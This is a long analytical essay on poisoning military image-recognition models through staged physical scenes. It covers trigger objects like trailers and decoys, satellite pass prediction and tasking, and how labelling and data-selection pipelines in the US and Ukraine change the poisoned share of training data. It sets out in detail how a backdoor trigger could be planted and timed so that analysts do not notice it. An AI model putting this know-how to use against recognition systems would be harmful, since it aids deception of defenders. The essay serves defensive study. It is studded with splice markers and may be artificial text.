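Aircraft also fly missions abroad, where the host country's vehicles and buildings surround them. The caption from Barksdale, for example, concerns a mission by American bombers to support NATO across the Atlantic. The owner still controls the aircraft's paint on such missions, so a staged marking would stay with the aircraft, whereas a staged trailer would have to be flown there.

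A defender can train on pictures of museum aircraft, which the adversary may never get to alter. MTARSI includes the B-29, A-26 and P-63, all aircraft from the Second World War, so at least some of its pictures probably show museum or display aircraft. Ukraine may already have used this approach. After its drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, press reports said that it had prepared its recognition software with pictures of Soviet-built bombers in a museum in Poltava. Even if Russia had covered every bomber at Engels with odd markings, those pictures would have been unaffected.

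A defender that has captured or bought enemy vehicles can arrange the scenes it records. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) notes that MSTAR, a standard set of radar images, covers ten types of military vehicle and came from Sandia National Laboratories. Most of the types are Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank, but the Americans recorded them on American ground, so the Soviet or Russian army controlled none of the scenes. Tanks are easier to obtain for this purpose than strategic bombers, which no army is likely to capture intact.

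Simulated images can dilute the poisoned examples of a class, and producing them requires no access to the real objects. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, 2021) combined 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft from real satellite pictures with about 630,000 simulated ones. Even if an opponent had staged every real example, it would have poisoned only 2.3% of the combined set. But this percentage probably overstates the protection, because simulated pictures look different from real ones. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* reports a large gap between the two in a set of radar images that mixes them. A model could learn to tell them apart and still rely on a staged cue, such as a trailer, whenever a picture looks real.

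### Estimates for four kinds of imagery

The ranges below are estimates that assume no simulated images and only pictures taken after the staging, so a is 1. For an older archive, the last column has to be multiplied by the share of pictures taken after the staging.

| Kind of imagery | Examples under the opponent's control (u) | Of those, examples with the staged pattern (f) | Resulting class share |
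|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of bases in peacetime, type not exported | 80–98% | 25–80% | 20–78% |
| Satellite images of bases in peacetime, type widely exported | 20–60% | 25–80% | 5–48% |
| Drone video in war, pattern with no other use | 50–95% | 1–20% | 0.5–19% |
| Warships in port | 80–95% | 20–70% | 16–67% |
| Warships at sea | 90–100% | 1–10% | 1–10% |

Wide-area background imagery is missing from the table because the poisoning rate describes it better than the class share does.

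For bases in peacetime, the high values of u come from the basing records. The values of f are a judgement about what a base can keep up. At the low end, the opponent stages scenes only at some bases, or only when it expects a satellite. At the high end, it parks the same equipment beside nearly every aircraft as a standing order, though some pictures still lack the equipment because of maintenance, snow clearance or aircraft on the taxiway. Even the low end for an unexported type is twice the highest class share that Dao and colleagues tested with correct labels.

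In war, commanders place vehicles to survive and fight, and drone video usually shows them on the move, under trees or already on fire. Both armies in Ukraine also use Soviet designs such as the T-72, so half or more of a type's examples could show the wrong side's vehicles. The low end of u allows for this. The range for f assumes that an army can put up dummies or staged arrangements by the hundred while it fields real vehicles by the thousand. If 250 staged vehicles and 5,000 ordinary ones are equally likely to be filmed, f is about 5%.

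The range would be much higher for a pattern that soldiers want anyway. Russian and Ukrainian crews welded metal screens over their tank turrets to protect against drones, and the screens became common. If the trigger were a detail of a useful fitting, perhaps its colour or shape, an army might get it onto more than half its tanks without persuading anyone that data poisoning was worth the trouble. The class share could then exceed 50%. But screens made by hand in the field vary a lot, so a factory would have to standardise the detail.

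Ships in port are similar to aircraft on a base, and a navy could use cranes, barges and awnings as props. Foreign visits and overseas shipyards keep u below 100%. At sea, the navy controls how the ship looks, but little surrounds it except water and perhaps an escort. The navy would have to paint the ship, put something on its deck or sail it in a fixed formation, all of which would be hard to sustain.

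How much the difference matters depends on where the archive's ships are. In HRSC2016, 2,886 of the 2,976 labelled ships (97%) are in pictures that include the shore, so staging in port would almost entirely determine the class share. Liu and colleagues also supplied 610 unlabelled pictures of Murmansk, of which 156 (26%) show only sea. A navy that tracks opposing ships on patrol would presumably have more open-ocean pictures than either collection, and a lower overall class share.

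An opponent can control very little of the imagery in a wide-area archive. The real images in *RarePlanes* cover 2,142 square kilometres at 112 locations, or about 19 square kilometres per location. An opponent who controlled everything at 100 locations of that size would control 1,900 square kilometres, about 0.0013% of the world's land. However, no archive samples the land evenly. If a dataset gives equal space to only 100 sites and the opponent controls one of them, the opponent's share is 1%. A range of 0.001% to 1% of all images covers both cases. Attacks on a model's general accuracy have usually needed at least 1% of the training set, so they look unrealistic even at the top of this range.

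### How many dummies a military can build

Decoys are the best public evidence of how many scenes an army can stage. Armies built them to draw fire, and none of the cases here is evidence of poisoning.

*The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Newsweek, 2000) described decoys that the Serbian side used during NATO's 1999 air campaign, including guns made of logs and old truck wheels, a missile launcher covered in material for milk cartons, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO aircraft attacked repeatedly. The article also reported that American investigators found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground, far fewer than NATO had claimed. The gap can't tell us how many decoys there were, because pilots can also miss or hit the same tank twice. But it does suggest that crude decoys could fool observers at high altitude, and a labeller looking at a satellite picture has some of the same difficulties.

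The Washington Post reported in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drone operators had evidently mistaken them for real launchers. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, told reporters in 2023 that it had built more than 250 dummy weapons for less than $1,000 each. Inflatech, a Czech manufacturer of inflatable dummies, said the same year that its decoys cost $10,000 to $100,000 each and that it could make about 50 a month. These numbers come from officials and manufacturers with an interest in making decoys look effective, and outsiders can't easily check them, but they are probably the right order of magnitude.

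At those prices, an adversary can afford hundreds of dummies. Two hundred and fifty cheap ones cost at most $250,000, and one manufacturer's yearly output of 600 inflatables would cost $6 million to $60 million. A single modern fighter costs more than most of that range. If 250 dummies of one type each appeared once in a training set with 1,117 genuine examples of that type (the MAR20 average per class), they would make up 18% of the class. With five pictures of each dummy, the share would be 53%. However, repeated pictures of a dummy in the same place add less than pictures of new dummies.

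The comparison overstates what the opponent can do, because most cheap dummies represent guns and launchers, and a full-size bomber is harder to imitate. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. These cost almost nothing, but a flat outline casts no shadow, and an analyst with a sharp picture would probably reject it. Even a convincing dummy doesn't overcome the weakness of correct labels, and its main advantage over a real aircraft is that it doesn't have to fly.

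Altered real aircraft are rarer, but in 2023 satellite pictures showed Tu-95 bombers at Engels with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Schuyler Moore, an American military official, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer-vision models to identify an aircraft. Confusing a trained model this way is evasion, but the natural remedy is to add pictures of the tyre-covered bombers to the training set, and the tyres then become part of what the model learns about the Tu-95. *Strategic aviation* put the operational fleet at 55 in 2020, before Russia lost some of them in the war. A few thousand tyres would have been enough to cover all of them, so an air force can cheaply change how a whole type of aircraft looks.

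### What staging costs the opponent

Ground crews have to remove the tyres before a flight and put them back afterwards. For a bomber that must be ready to take off at short notice, the delay could be a bigger problem than the price of the tyres. A trailer under the wing obstructs fuel trucks and loading crews. Fixed paint is less trouble day to day, but whenever the opponent doesn't want the model to fail, it has to keep the trigger off or away from the aircraft, and repainting takes an aircraft out of use.

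Staging valuable aircraft for satellites also means leaving them outdoors, where they are easier to attack. Ukrainian drones destroyed several bombers parked in the open in June 2025. An air force that expects such attacks would prefer to shelter its aircraft and move them often between bases, which reduces the number of pictures and breaks up any fixed arrangement. This makes it harder to poison a model during a war, when doing so would be more useful to the adversary.

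The arrangement has to be consistent for the model to learn it, but this also makes it easier for analysts to notice. They can compare pictures of the same base from different dates, as Liu and colleagues could with the old harbour pictures on Google Earth. If identical yellow trailers appear at six tanker bases within a month, somebody may ask why. Introducing them over several years would look more natural, but a in the formula would stay low for longer. Many people would also handle the order to park the trailers, and a base commander who finds them in the way may move them.

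Until the opponent uses the trailers to deceive the model, they help the other side, because both the model and an analyst who has noticed them can use them to pick out tankers under nets or in blurred pictures. The opponent has to accept being easier to recognise for years in exchange for one chance at deception, either by parking the tankers without their trailers or by parking the trailers beside something else.

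## What the adversary must know about when images are taken

A trailer parked under a wing gets in the ground crew's way, so a base might prefer to put it out just before a satellite passes and tow it away afterwards. That requires a timetable, which anyone can calculate for many satellites, but it shows only when a satellite could take a picture, and operators leave most of those opportunities unused.

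### Predicting a pass

A satellite in low orbit follows a path that changes little from one day to the next. Six numbers describe the orbit and the satellite's place in it at a given moment: the orbit's size, shape and tilt against the equator, two angles that fix which way it is turned, and the satellite's position along it. Free software uses these numbers to calculate where the satellite will be at any later minute and which part of the Earth will lie below. It then lists the periods when the satellite will be high enough above the horizon at a chosen place.

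USA 129, an American photographic satellite of the 1990s, circled the Earth 14.74 times a day, or once every 98 minutes. The Earth turned 24 degrees during each circuit, which moved the satellite's path about 2,700 kilometres west at the equator. Most circuits therefore passed far from any given place. The useful ones came in small groups, typically two in the morning and one or two at night.

The United States stopped publishing the orbits of its spy satellites in 1983. Loeb (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *Hobbyists Track Down Spies in Sky* that hobbyists then worked out the orbits with binoculars and stopwatches and posted the results online. For other countries' spy satellites, they could use data that the American government published.

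A week after India's nuclear tests of 11 May 1998, Allen Thomson, a retired CIA scientist, used the posted orbits to list the passes of five American satellites, three with cameras and two with radar, over the Pokhran test site. *India evaded sypsats?* (Thomson, 1998) lists 68 passes from 6 to 10 May, nearly 14 a day, with gaps of three to almost eight hours between some of them. Thomson made the list after the tests, but its orbital data dated from 29 April to 5 May, so someone with the same data could have made it beforehand.

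Orbital data become less accurate with age, mainly because the thin air at orbital height slows a satellite by a varying amount. This hardly matters for staging, because a prediction that is two minutes off is still good enough for deciding when to tow out a trailer.

A deliberate change of orbit is a bigger problem because it can eventually make an old prediction wrong by hours. Satellites in the 1990s rarely changed orbit because doing so uses up fuel, as Krishnan and Jose (1998) pointed out in *Feint and jab*. Such changes may become more common. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *China's Growing Armada Of Spy Satellites*, quote an American general who expects satellites to become "inherently maneuverable" within a generation.

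A large military can track the new orbit, however. China uses at least 10 satellites and ground sensors to watch other objects in space, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). It also reports that in May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine used for intelligence. Getting that close requires knowing an orbit much more precisely than predicting a pass over an airfield does.

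### From a pass to a usable picture

A camera that takes sharp pictures from orbit records only a narrow strip of ground, whose width, called the swath, is commonly 10 to 20 kilometres. The satellite can tilt sideways to photograph places away from its path. From a height of 500 kilometres, tilting up to 45 degrees either way lets it reach a band about 1,000 kilometres wide. A swath of 13 kilometres covers little more than 1% of that band, so the operator must choose a few places to photograph on every pass.

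Pointing sideways also reduces detail. At 45 degrees the target is about 1.4 times as far away, and the camera views the ground at a slant. A pixel that would cover 0.3 by 0.3 metres directly below the satellite covers roughly 0.4 by 0.6 metres. The 6-metre trailer, which filled 160 pixels from straight above, fills fewer than 60, and the aircraft may hide part of it.

Daylight also limits the number of useful passes. Of the 68 passes in Thomson's list, 49 were by the camera satellites, and 23 of those were in daylight, all between about 9 a.m. and 2:15 p.m. The satellite climbed more than 45 degrees above the horizon in only seven of these daylight passes. So out of nearly 14 passes a day, only one or two gave a good daylight view. The camera satellites could also record infrared at night, but thermal images don't show colors, such as the yellow of a trailer.

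Cloud or dust can obscure a base even when a reconnaissance pass is well placed. The adversary can see the sky over its own base, so it has a fair idea of which passes could have produced a clear image.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so many more of their passes are usable. But radar records how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, not their colour. Metal edges and corners look bright, while a wooden or fabric dummy may barely show unless it has reflectors. To poison a model trained on radar images, the adversary would have to arrange metal and shapes, and might need a different trigger from the one it uses for cameras.

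### How often satellites come over now

A satellite crosses most latitudes twice on each circuit. If it makes N circuits a day and can reach a band W kilometres wide, a place at latitude φ comes within reach about

2 × N × W / (40,000 × cos φ)

times a day. With 15 circuits, a band of 1,000 kilometres and a latitude of 45 degrees, that is about once a day, counting both day and night. Thomson's list gives the same answer. In 25 of the 68 passes the satellite climbed above 45 degrees, which is one such pass a day for each of the five satellites.

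Today's fleets are far larger. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, reports launching more than 200 satellites over the past few years, many of them for a new, large constellation (NRO, 2026). The U.S. Space Force credits China with more than 510 satellites that can collect intelligence, as of July 2026. *More to See and More to Hide* (Wilson, 2021) puts the 2018 figure at 122. Some of the 510 collect radio signals and may take no pictures.

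Official revisit times for these fleets, meaning the time between chances to photograph a place, don't appear to be public. NRO says its new constellation is shortening them. By the formula above, 200 imaging satellites spread evenly around the Earth would provide about 200 chances a day, or one every seven minutes. The American fleet probably provides fewer, because not all of its satellites take pictures and those launched together may pass close together. Still, gaps of several hours like those at Pokhran have probably disappeared, at least for a country that both fleets watch closely.

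Commercial companies advertise their revisit times. According to Wilson, Planet had about 150 satellites in 2018 and could photograph the whole Earth once a day. Maxar, another American company, was then planning satellites that would reportedly return to some places up to 40 times a day. The company, now called Vantor, finished launching the first six of them in 2025 and has advertised up to 15 visits a day. These figures are best cases, usually for favourable latitudes, and don't allow for cloud.

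The adversary must also know when satellites that belong to neither side take images. The U.S. Space Force reports that Russian private military companies bought pictures from a Chinese company, Spacety, for use in Ukraine. A timetable that covered only Russian satellites would have left out Spacety's.

### Whether anybody pointed the camera

Tasking is the decision to point a sensor at a particular place at a particular time. An adversary who can predict every pass still doesn't know which passes the other side will use to take images.

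American satellites passed over Pokhran far more often than they photographed it. Wilson cites news reports that they covered the test site only once every three days. By Thomson's list, they passed over it about 41 times in that period. If each coverage took one pass, the United States used about one pass in 41, or one in 14 counting only daylight passes by camera satellites. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the American Congress, describes the watch on the site as regular but not constant.

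The NRO's new constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. If each covered a single place, that would be enough to photograph 1,100 places once a day, or 100 places eleven times a day. The average is a poor guide to how often a particular site is photographed, because a base for nuclear bombers is presumably a high priority, while a minor airfield may go weeks without being photographed.

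Nothing on the ground shows that a satellite has taken a picture. Commercial images are a partial exception, because companies publish some of them and let customers search their catalogues for the rest. Trevithick and Altman report that early in 2026, annotated pictures by a Chinese company, MizarVision, circulated on social media and showed the American build-up in the Middle East. The Americans could therefore see some of what the company had photographed and how somebody had marked it, but not what China's military satellites had recorded over the same bases.

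Planet's daily survey doesn't require anyone to choose individual places, so the adversary doesn't have to predict when a site will be photographed. But the survey's pictures have a resolution of roughly 3 metres, which is too coarse for a trigger as small as the trailer, and the sharper pictures depend on tasking.

### Pokhran and Chandipur

India's 1998 nuclear tests are the main precedent for using knowledge of a country's satellites against it. Retellings have embellished the story, so this account begins with the best-documented parts.

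In late 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran. The American ambassador showed one of the pictures to a senior Indian official and urged India not to test (Burr, 2013). India held off. Best suggests that the protest may also have taught the Indians what the satellites could see.

The tests of 11 May 1998 then took the United States by surprise. George Tenet, who led the CIA, admitted that "we did not predict these particular Indian nuclear tests". The satellites had been taking pictures, though. An American official told CBS News that recent activity had looked routine, and according to Burr the imagery could have given early warning if analysts had examined it in time. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, quotes an outside expert, John Pike, who said that the system collected far more for its archive than anybody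 looked at straight away. (For poisoning, an unexamined picture isn't necessarily wasted, since somebody may label it years later.)

Indian experts immediately said that timing had helped hide the preparations. R.R. Subramanian, a physicist at a New Delhi institute, told Diamond that India only had to move people and materials while the satellites were elsewhere. U.R. Rao, a member of India's Space Commission, was more guarded in The Week's *How India outwitted US spy satellites* (1998), stressing secrecy and minimal activity at the site.

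Most of the vivid details come from later accounts. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) describes army engineers who did much of their work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking place by dawn, so that it would seem not to have moved. They also shaped heaps of sand like the local dunes and replanted vegetation over buried cables. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) gives much the same account and adds that visiting scientists wore army fatigues. Clark draws partly on a New York Times article published two weeks after the tests, so at least the outline of the story dates from that time.

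Some satellites could still see the engineers when they worked at night. More than half the passes in Thomson's list came after dark, and the radar satellites could image without light. The safest hours were from about 2:40 to 9 in the morning, when a radar satellite passed once on four of the five nights and there were no other passes.

Some of the apparently careful timing may have been chance. The explosion came about two hours after one pass and two and a half hours before the next. But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the team had meant to fire at about 9 in the morning and waited until 3:45 in the afternoon because the wind was blowing towards villages. If they had fired at 9, the first of six passes would have followed within an hour. The delay also makes it hard to believe Krishnan and Jose's claim that India chose a Monday afternoon so that the American analysts would be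 off duty.

It is also unclear whether India chose the season to avoid being seen. Tenet told lawmakers that India had deliberately picked a time when frequent sandstorms would block the cameras' view. But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the organisers picked the earliest practical date after the president's trip abroad. They had ruled out an earlier date because a leading scientist's daughter was getting married.

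The activity at Chandipur, a missile range on India's east coast, came closest to staging. Krishnan and Jose reported nine days after the tests that India had unloaded heavy equipment there for a month. The equipment was for the Trishul, a short-range air-defence missile, but it looked like preparations for the Agni, a much larger ballistic missile that the Americans watched closely. Clark describes this as a deliberate diversion and says American satellites "reportedly" concentrated on Chandipur, with little or no coverage of Pokhran.

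The evidence for the diversion is thin. Krishnan and Jose name no source for it, and the head of the American inquiry into the failure gave the story little credence in June 1998. It is also hard to reconcile with officials' statements that recent pictures of Pokhran looked routine, since satellites must still have been photographing the site. The two ranges are more than 1,600 kilometres apart, mostly from west to east, so a satellite in a good position to photograph one usually could not have photographed the other well. A diversion would therefore probably have taken up more of the analysts' time than of the satellites' camera time.

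India concealed its activity at Pokhran and may also have had some influence on tasking. This wasn't poisoning, because nobody is known to have trained a model on the pictures. The Chandipur story, if true, does include one element of poisoning. In that story, American analysts misidentified equipment for one missile as equipment for another, so a developer who later trained a model on those pictures would have used false labels that India had deliberately led the analysts to write.

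### Why staging needs less exact timing

Someone hiding a secret has to succeed on every pass, whereas someone building up poisoned pictures can afford to miss some. Suppose that 60 passes occur during an operation and that each has a 5% chance of being one the opponent failed to predict, perhaps because of a manoeuvre or an unlisted satellite. The chance that at least one pass comes as a surprise is

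1 − 0.95^60

or about 95%. If a single picture is enough to give the secret away, concealment will probably fail. A display staged for the predicted passes is still in place for 95% of them.

| Chance that a pass is unpredicted | Chance of at least one surprise in 60 passes | Passes that meet the display |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The middle column is pessimistic for the hider because it assumes that every surprise pass produces a clear picture. If only a quarter of them do, the chance of failure at a 5% miss rate falls from 95% to 53%, which is still too high for hiding a nuclear test. The last column barely depends on such assumptions. Even if the opponent misses one pass in five, four fifths of the possible pictures can show the staged scene, so the class share falls by only a fifth.

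An adversary who keeps a display in place permanently doesn't need to know when images are taken. If identical trailers always stand beside the tankers, every usable picture shows them, whichever satellite took it. This is the simplest method for an adversary who can tolerate the inconvenience and doesn't mind being seen.

A base that tows its trailers away between passes has some of the hider's problem again, because a surprise picture shows the tankers without them. One such picture does little harm to the poisoning, since it only adds a clean example. But an analyst who compares it with the others may notice that the trailers appear only at certain hours, and 60 passes have a good chance of including such a picture. An air force might accept that risk if it has few dummies and wants to move them between bases, or if it needs the apron clear for most of the day.

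Timing matters more once the adversary is using a backdoor than while planting it. The trigger has to be in view during the pass that produces the image the model will examine, and one miss could reveal the aircraft. If the area could be imaged every few minutes, the trigger would have to stay in place for the whole operation.

### Drones and aircraft

Reconnaissance aircraft and drones have no public timetable. They take off when a commander wants pictures and can change course on the way, so the adversary cannot calculate the time of the next flight from last week's data. The adversary may detect a large aircraft on radar early enough to move something, but a small drone can arrive unnoticed.

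A drone may also circle a place for hours, while a satellite passes within minutes. A crew that brings out the trailer in response to a drone overhead therefore risks being recorded doing so. For drone video, a realistic plan has to rely on things that are always there, such as paint or a standard fitting.

Even afterwards, the opponent may not know which sensor took a picture. When the Pentagon released photographs of bombed Iraqi targets in December 1998, officials wouldn't tell Loeb whether satellites, U-2 spy planes or drones had taken them.

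The difference between satellites and aircraft is also shrinking. Machi (2026), in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*, reports that the NRO's constellation now helps track moving ground targets. Such frequent observation might reveal a column of trailers setting off across an airfield shortly before each camera satellite arrives.

### How long it takes to collect 250 pictures

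The number of usable pictures of a staged scene is roughly

passes a day × share tasked × share clear × number of sites × days

Suppose that satellites with sharp cameras make two good daylight passes a day over a base, that the side collecting the images uses half of those passes, and that the sky is clear for half of the ones it uses. The result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 usable pictures a day. The adversary would have to keep up the display for 500 days at one site, or 50 days at ten sites, to accumulate 250 pictures. The figure of 250 comes from the language-model experiments and is only an example.

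| Good passes a day | Tasked | Clear | Sites | Usable pictures a day | Days to reach 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 125 |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |

The last row shows why a larger fleet doesn't necessarily photograph a base more often. If the fleet makes ten times as many passes but the operator uses a tenth as large a share of them, the number of pictures stays the same. At the reported 1998 rate for Pokhran, one coverage every three days, 250 pictures of a single site would have taken more than two years even if every one had been clear.

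These times are averages. If every pass were independent, the time for a single site would usually fall within about 55 days of the 500-day average. But cloudy days tend to cluster, and darkness and cloud may hide a northern base for most of a winter. An opponent who starts in October could have made very little progress by March, which matters if the training cut-off falls in spring.

One picture can contain several staged aircraft. Pictures in MAR20 show six aircraft on average. With six tankers on the apron, 250 poisoned examples would take only 42 pictures, or about 83 days at a single base. But repeated views of one base add less than views of new ones, so 50 days at ten bases should add more than 500 days at one.

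The adversary can calculate the passes in the formula, observe the weather and choose the sites, but it has to guess the share of passes on which the satellite is tasked to take an image. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At a single base, a share of 5% instead of 50% would increase the time needed from 500 days to 5,000, or nearly 14 years.

The opponent could try to raise the tasked share, as India supposedly did at Chandipur. If unusual activity at the base raised it from 50% to 80%, the wait for 250 pictures would fall from 500 days to about 313. But the activity would also attract analysts who look closely at each picture and are the most likely to question the purpose of the trailers.

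## Which collected images become training data

A picture of the yellow trailers in an archive has no effect on a model until the model is trained on it. Sensors add pictures to an archive automatically, but a labelled set grows only as fast as people can make or check the labels.

### More pictures than people can examine

In 1998 John Pike told AP that American satellites took more pictures than analysts looked at. Drones widened that gap. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, an American policy institute. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, the satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

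The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* describes a process that sends all the collected data through recognition models, which mark possible objects. A model may therefore examine nearly every picture today, but it learns only from those included in a training run. People still prepare those runs, as Frank Whitworth, then the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), stressed in GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*.

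### What the American contracts reveal

NGA analyses American satellite and aerial imagery and produces computer-vision models for Project Maven. In September 2024 it invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over up to seven years, which NGA (2024) called its largest such effort to date. A year later it awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up (NGA, *Contract Announcements*). One of the start-up's partners is Vantor, formerly Maxar (Breaking Defense, *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*), which takes satellite pictures and is also helping to label them.

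If one checked label costs $1 to $10, which is a guess, the agency could label about 70 million to 700 million objects before reaching the contract's ceiling. The NRO's new constellation would make 2.8 million collections in seven years at its 2025 rate, so the contract could pay for 25 to 250 labelled objects in each.

An agency might be able to label a fair share of its satellite pictures if it wanted only the military aircraft in each one. But a single picture of a city can contain tens of thousands of cars, and the labelling contract also has to cover drone video, other satellites and work on text. Most satellite images probably go unlabelled, though this is unproven because no agency appears to publish the share it labels. Most video almost certainly goes unlabelled.

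NGA hasn't published its rules for choosing pictures or its retraining intervals, and it posted the full request for bids on a classified website. In Maven Smart System, the software that shows the models' results to American forces, users can check labels that a model has proposed. CSIS doesn't say whether those checked labels are used in training. If they are, the next training set will mostly contain pictures in which an earlier model found something. Pictures of aircraft that the earlier model missed would tend to be left out, so several later versions could miss the same aircraft.

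### Ukraine's drone video

Ukraine has published more about its data than any other country at war. OCHI, a non-profit system, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder told Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, that by December 2024 it had stored two million hours of video and was adding five or six terabytes a day. At 30 frames a second, two million hours contain 216 billion frames.

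Ukraine's defence ministry runs a separate programme called Avengers. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026) reports that the programme's labelled set holds five million frames, mostly from DELTA, the military's battle-management system. At 30 frames per second, that is about 46 hours of video. The ministry's detection software processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. If those streams averaged ten minutes, one month would contain at least 1.8 billion frames, and the labelled set would equal less than 0.3% of them. The ten-minute average is an assumption, but a month of streams would contain more frames than the labelled set even if they averaged two seconds.

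The defence minister said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, which suggests an average of between 50 and 500 frames per flight. A Russian unit that staged a scene for one drone might therefore get a few hundred poisoned frames into the training set if somebody chose that flight's footage, though the frames would closely resemble each other.

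CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes how the Avengers team built the set. The ministry didn't have enough people, so volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. The team wrote common standards that covered resolution, season and other details, and developed models to help the labellers. It also built a separate validation set, with tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

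A separate test set guards better against staged scenes appearing in both training and testing if the team kept whole sites and vehicles apart, rather than only individual pictures, as in HRSC2016's random split. The paper doesn't specify which approach the team used.

Developers outside the ministry train on selected parts of the set. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height. A company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of tanks, as one Ukrainian expert explains in CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. The staged share of a class can therefore be higher or lower in a selection than in the full set. Suppose the set has 5,000 frames of one tank type, 250 of them (5%) staged. If high-flying drones took 1,000 of those frames, including 200 of the staged ones, a model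 trained only on footage from high-flying drones would learn that tank type from frames that are 20% staged.

The largest labelled collection on offer comes from an American company, Enabled Intelligence. Its chief executive says in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that the company has more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video, already labelled and checked. Watching all of it once would take 250 people a year of full-time work, so software probably carried most labels from one frame to the next while people checked a sample. The company didn't disclose where the footage came from.

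Several countries may soon train models on the same data. Britain gained access to the Avengers data in August 2026, and *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that it may use the data to identify targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies already train models in a related government platform, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*. British models could therefore also learn a pattern that Russian troops staged for Ukrainian drones.

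### Russia and China

Russia has used target recognition in its Lancet attack drones, but it has published no comparable figures for its archive or labelling. Two Western analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia is behind Ukraine in organising its data. Its systems are fragmented and mostly serve senior commands. Russian forces couldn't save much of their footage because they had relied on Western servers.

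If Ukraine staged scenes to poison the training data, many of the pictures would have no effect because nobody would save the footage. Each staged picture that was saved would have more influence, however, because the developers would have a smaller archive to choose from.

There seem to be no public figures on the size of the Chinese military's image archive, the number of labelled images, or how often the military retrains its models. Chinese research groups built the MAR20, HRSC2016 and FAIR1M datasets, and the Chinese company MizarVision has annotated images of American forces, but this indirect evidence doesn't establish what the military trains on.

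### How the choice of pictures changes the poisoned share

Suppose an archive has 4,000 pictures of one tanker aircraft and 400 of them show staged scenes, a class share of 10%. If q is the share in the archive, and r is how many times likelier a staged picture is than an ordinary one to enter the training set, the class share in the training set is

q × r / (q × r + 1 − q)

With random sampling, r is 1, so the staged share stays at 10% on average and only the number of staged pictures falls. If the developers label one picture in ten, they get about 40 staged ones, usually between 29 and 51. The table shows the effect of other selection rules. Its inputs are illustrative because no military has published the real ones.

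| Rule | Staged pictures chosen | All tanker pictures chosen | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of one in ten | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| Every picture of this rare type | 400 | 4,000 | 10% |
| Uncertain pictures first, staged ones five times as likely | 143 | 400 | 36% |
| Uncertain pictures first, staged ones a fifth as likely | 9 | 400 | 2% |
| One picture per scene, from 10 staged and 900 ordinary scenes | 10 | 910 | 1% |
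| Quality filter that keeps 80% of staged and 40% of ordinary pictures | 320 | 1,760 | 18% |
| Random sample plus 1,600 simulated pictures | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |

Giving priority to rare types helps the opponent by increasing the number of staged images in the training data. If the developers want every tanker picture they can find, they will include all 400 staged ones.

Removing near-duplicates hurts an opponent who relies on a few scenes, but does little against one who parks the trailers at many bases for years, since those pictures differ in weather, angle and season. It could even raise the staged pictures' share of the training data, if most of the ordinary pictures came from a few long drone videos and a larger fraction of them were removed.

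Quality filters favour a prepared opponent, because a display timed for clear skies and good daylight passes yields sharper pictures than an ordinary day at the base. Filters also discard staged pictures in which haze hid the trailer, but those would have taught the model little anyway. The Avengers team, by contrast, gives computing priority to poor-quality recorded video that people find hard to read. It isn't public whether the team picks training frames by the same rule. The ministry says it adds data with practical value in combat, which would favour a dummy gun near the front over an odd arrangement at a quiet depot.

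Balancing the classes can reduce the poison or amplify it. If the developers cap each type at 400 pictures, they discard most of the tanker pictures and most of the poison. If they start with 400 tanker pictures and show each one ten times per pass because the type is rare, the 40 staged pictures are still 10% of the class, but the model trains on them as often as it would on 400 pictures shown once. The developers could also cap the number of pictures from each airfield, which would limit staging at a single base but not staging spread across all of them.

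Simulated pictures dilute the poisoned data, but their designers may copy the poisoned pattern. A designer who wants realistic scenes and sees a yellow trailer beside every real tanker might well put one beside every simulated tanker. Western developers also photograph mock-up targets, according to Euromaidan Press. These photographs avoid the problem if the developers choose the surroundings.

### When the model helps choose its own lessons

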